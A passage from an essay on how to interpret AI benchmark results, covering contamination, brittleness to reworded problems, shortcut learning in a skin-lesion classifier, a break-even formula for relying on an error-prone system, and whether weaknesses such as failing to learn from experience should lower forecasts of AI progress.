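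Prior exposure is a serious objection to a score on old public questions, but it can't explain success on problems that nobody had solved before, such as the Riemann hypothesis. People have written a great deal about the game Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old, so Epoch AI also tested the models on its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest difficulty, compared with 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't mean that the model played better, but knowledge of the old game can't be the whole explanation for its success.

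Mitchell next objects that a model may answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it. Her main example is Apple's problem about Oliver's kiwis. Many models subtracted the five smaller kiwis from the total, even though their size didn't affect the count. A pupil who understood the sum could handle that detail without having seen it before. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

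But Apple's results varied between models. One small model's accuracy fell by more than 60 percentage points when the researchers added irrelevant details, while that of OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest they tested, fell by fewer than 20. The researchers also didn't test people on the altered problems. School problems rarely include a number that pupils don't need, so some pupils would probably subtract the small kiwis too.

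All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. More recent tests of the same kind of weakness give mixed results. The strongest models rarely missed the unstated requirements in Li and colleagues' questions, but nearly half of the traps in Wu and colleagues' benchmark misled even the best model. Irrelevant details evidently still caused strong models to make errors in mid-2026, at least on questions researchers had selected for their difficulty.

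Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants' experiment, thinks the weaknesses have since changed. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls the new model "almost" AGI, which he defines as matching most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He still finds areas where it falls well behind people, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. In one of his tests, Fable 5.2 turned a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights and the knob, and wrote six games, succeeding on the first attempt. Mollick chose his own tests and had early access to the model, so his account is evidence of what it can do at its best, not of how often it performs that well.

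A system may also be right for the wrong reasons. Mitchell describes a program from 2018 that was very good at telling harmless skin lesions from cancerous ones in photographs. It relied partly on rulers, which doctors had more often placed beside the cancerous ones. Such a program could score well on photographs from the same source but be dangerous in a clinic that never uses rulers, or always does.

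This objection is strongest when researchers can see only the final answer. It is much weaker when they can check each step, as with a proof in Lean, or change the question so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer, as Li and colleagues did with their paired errands. The objection also applies to failures. The program would call a dangerous lesion harmless more often if the photograph had no ruler, and that mistake would be misleading evidence about how well it judged the rest of the picture.

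Mitchell concludes that benchmark scores rarely predict what a system can do in the real world. The gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at Epoch AI supports her conclusion, since it had not shown in their index values. But scores on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real projects and human judges, rose steeply while benchmark scores were also rising. Benchmarks can therefore exaggerate the level of ability and still correctly show that it is increasing.

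### Whether to rely on a system

Two people can agree on how often a system fails and make opposite decisions about using it. Let $p$ be its chance of success, $G$ what the user gains from a success, and $L$ what an uncorrected failure costs. Using the system is worthwhile on average if

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose AI saves $100 worth of time on each document. If a bad internal memo costs $50 to fix, the system needs to succeed only a third of the time to break even. If an invented citation in a court filing costs $10,000, it needs to succeed more than 99% of the time. A system that is 95% reliable is therefore very useful for memos but a liability for court filings. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark that IBTimes UK describes, reflects this by giving zero to any work with a serious factual error, however good the rest is.

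A weakness should count heavily when someone is deciding whether to rely on a system for a given job. They need to ask whether the job includes the weak step, how often the system gets it wrong, whether anybody would notice, and how much harm a mistake would do. Strength at other tasks doesn't reduce the risk. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. He considers it highly useful to people who can set up the work so that it doesn't need to make that judgment. People who can't do so have a reason to choose a different model.

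The same weakness should count much less in judging how capable the system is, because it is one result among many, and a single failure doesn't show how fast the system is improving. A manager at Epoch AI looking for a model to replace an employee should care that none met the standard. Someone judging Fable 5.2's ability should care more that it met 82% of the requirements, and someone judging the rate of progress should care most about the rise from 65%.

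Some weaknesses deserve more weight than this because many jobs depend on the missing ability. Learning from experience is a plausible example. Epoch AI had models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for July reports little evidence that they learned from their mistakes. An employee with that problem would need the same corrections every week. If this weakness lasts, it could limit AI in many kinds of work and would be a good reason to lower an estimate of AI's general usefulness. To lower a forecast of AI progress as well, a sceptic would need to show which future advances depend on that ability, and why developers are unlikely to improve it or find a way around it.
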